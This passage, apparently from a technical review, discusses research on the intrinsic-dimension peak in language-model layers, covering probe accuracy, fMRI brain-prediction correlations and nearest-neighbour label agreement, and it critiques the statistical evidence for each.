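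These p-values treat the 15 points as independent, although they come from only five models. Each model's onset is nearly the same for all three text collections, so there are only about five separate values. With five points, a $\rho$ of 0.7 would have a p-value of 0.23, and only a perfect ranking would bring it below 0.05. OPT, whose peak starts about ten layers later than the others, may account for much of the correlation.

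The correlation between surprisal and peak height may come from the texts rather than the models. Every model had its lowest peak on BookCorpus, the collection least like the training data, and the models probably also predict it worst, which would be enough to produce a negative correlation. Surprisal also isn't strictly comparable between models, because they split text into tokens differently and longer tokens are usually harder to predict.

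Comparisons within one model family avoid some of these problems. Larger Pythia models predict text better and have higher peaks, and the peak also grows during training. But peak height can't be a general measure of quality, since fine-tuning and solved examples gave Llama-3-8B about the same accuracy with peaks of 21 and 16.5.

A survey by Joshi and colleagues gives some independent support to the result on onset. The models that performed well had earlier peaks and steeper declines, though the peaks were clearer in the MLP outputs than in the residual stream, where Cheng and colleagues measured them. Larger models also tend to peak earlier, so size could explain both the early peak and the better performance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an early peak helps because it leaves more layers for refining the prediction.

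### What can a classifier read at the peak?

Cheng and colleagues used probes to find out what the peak layers contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from one layer's vectors, while the language model stays unchanged. They trained a separate probe with one hidden layer of 200 units for each layer and task.

| Task | What the probe must determine | Accuracy across the layers |
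|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | which of five length ranges the sentence falls into | drops sharply at the start of the peak or shortly before |
| Word Content | which of 1,000 given words the sentence contains | drops after the first few layers, tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | reaches or nearly reaches its maximum within the peak |
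| Coordination Inversion | whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | reaches or nearly reaches its maximum within the peak |
| Odd Man Out | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | reaches or nearly reaches its maximum within the peak |

Information about length and individual words thus becomes harder to read as information about grammar and meaning becomes easier. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the probes trained on the real labels weren't just memorising the examples. The results for grammar and meaning were similar in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters.

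In most transformers, information about the whole sentence should become easier to read over the early layers anyway, because self-attention is still gathering it. OPT is a better test because its intrinsic dimension peaks later than in the other models, and its accuracy on grammar and meaning also levels off later. This makes a coincidence less likely, but OPT is only one model.

Cheng and colleagues left out five other tasks from the same collection. On three of them, which concern tense and whether the subject or object is singular or plural, accuracy was close to its maximum at every layer. The researchers suspected that the probes were using shortcuts. Another possibility is that some grammatical information is already easy to read before the peak.

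They also tested whether each layer's vectors were useful for practical tasks. They used linear classifiers to separate positive from negative film reviews (25,000 examples) and toxic from harmless online comments (30,588 examples). In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the ID peak and stayed high in the later layers, where ID is lower. The peak therefore marks where the information first becomes easy to read.

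Information imbalance, which measures how well neighbours in one layer predict neighbours in another, shows a similar pattern. Before the peak, the neighbours quickly become less like the first layer's, but they get only slightly better at predicting the last layer's. Near the output, they become more like the neighbours in both the first and last layers. This would fit the recovery in Word Content, since the model has to predict a specific next word.

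The imbalance between models is low where their ID peaks, but it is sometimes low at other layers too. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that a high ID may be sufficient, but not necessary, for two models to be similar.

### Predicting brain activity

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compared each layer's ID with how well that layer predicts human brain activity. Cheng and Antonello used existing fMRI recordings of three people who listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. For each layer, they fitted a linear model that predicts the signal in every voxel from the layer's vectors for the words in the story.

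The table shows how closely the accuracy of these predictions followed three measures of dimension from layer to layer, averaged over voxels.

| Measure of dimension | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal components for 99% of the variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

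These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both curves tend to rise and fall smoothly. Two parabolas over 25 layers have a correlation of 0.85 even if their peaks are two layers apart. Any other property that peaks in the middle layers could match brain predictions about as well.

Counting principal components works about as well as GRIDE, so the result isn't specific to nonlinear measures of intrinsic dimension. The result may partly reflect the use of a linear model, which has more independent features to combine when a layer's activations vary along more directions.

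The results over training are stronger evidence. Cheng and Antonello measured nine checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 1,000 to the end of training. The ID peak moved during training and settled at layer 13, where brain predictions were also best. Across all layers and checkpoints, ID and brain-prediction accuracy correlated at 0.94. The position of a layer in the architecture can't explain this match, because the architecture stayed the same. General improvement during training could still raise both measures.

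In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted brain activity best. After that layer, the error in predicting the next token from a layer's vector began to fall sharply, while brain predictions got worse. Cheng and Antonello conclude that language models resemble the brain because both build abstract features, not because both predict the next word. The change was more gradual in Pythia, and the match with ID was weaker in the primary auditory cortex, which processes basic properties of sound. Cheng and Antonello also acknowledge that similarity alone reveals little about how the brain works.

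### Is meaning strongest at the peak or in the valley?

Valeriani and colleagues found the most information about meaning in the valley after the peak of intrinsic dimension. They scored each layer by the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. For proteins, the labels were 288 superfamilies, groups of proteins with a common ancestor. They left out neighbours from the same family, a smaller group of close relatives, so a layer scored high only if it placed distantly related proteins near each other.

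In ESM-2, the score rose through the peak, reached about 0.8 on the low-ID plateau, and fell to 0.4 at the last hidden layer. In a search for related proteins, using a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6% without further training.

In iGPT, images most often had neighbours from their own category at a relative depth of about 0.4. The average share of same-category neighbours there was 0.15 in the small model, 0.27 in the medium and 0.35 in the large. The small model has no separate ID valley, so category information can be strongest at this depth even without a valley.

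The valley also forms later in training than the peak. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak appeared within 10,000 steps, and the ID of the plateau fell substantially between steps 10,000 and 30,000. The large iGPT started with a flat curve and developed its first peak before its valley. Valeriani and colleagues connect this later compression with the emergence of meaningful features.

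The difference between text and other data doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In a preliminary test, Valeriani and colleagues ran sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment, through Llama-2-70B. Neighbouring representations most often shared a sentiment label at the first low point in ID, at a relative depth of 0.3.

The different methods may explain part of the disagreement, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. Valeriani and colleagues used nearest neighbours instead of trained classifiers, which could matter a great deal. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ by 4 on average along one axis, and reviews with the same label vary along every axis with a standard deviation of 1. A trained classifier can use that one axis alone and get about 98% of the reviews right, however many other axes there are.

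A review's nearest neighbours depend on all the axes. A difference in label adds 16 to the squared distance between two reviews. With 5 axes, this is 2.5 times the standard deviation of squared distances between reviews with the same label. With 100 axes, it is only 0.6 times that standard deviation, so many neighbours will have a different label.

Both findings could therefore be correct. Sentiment may become readable at the peak, while many other properties still affect the distances between texts. It may dominate those distances only after the other properties have faded. This would also explain why the trained classifiers remain accurate after the peak.

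Averaging over tokens seems a less likely explanation than the type of classifier. Roschmann and colleagues also averaged over tokens, but their trained classifiers worked best at layers with a high ID. Their images were unusual, though. In a language model, averaging could still weaken information about the whole text, because the average includes early tokens, whose representations contain no information about the text that follows them.

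The choice of texts may matter too. Cheng and colleagues used general passages to locate the peak but other datasets to train their classifiers, whereas Valeriani and colleagues used the same film-review sentences for both measurements. Applying both classifiers to the same model and texts, with and without averaging, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Removing layers and limiting dimension

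Changing the peak layers could show whether the model's performance depends on them. Cheng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which removing late layers from language models, apart from the last layer, did less harm than removing earlier ones. This fits the idea that the peak layers are important, but the layers before the peak could be just as important. A more specific test would remove equal numbers of layers before, within and after the peak.

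Cheng and colleagues also propose limiting the dimension of individual layers while a model processes text. One could do this by keeping only some of the directions in which a layer's vectors vary. But if performance fell, the cause could be the loss of particular information rather than the lower ID. A fair comparison would remove an equal share of the variance in ways that lower the estimated ID by different amounts.

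Even then, the ID estimate and performance can change independently. For example, rescaling units in a ReLU network can change the estimate without changing any output. An experiment would therefore have to show which directions the later layers use, as well as how many there are.
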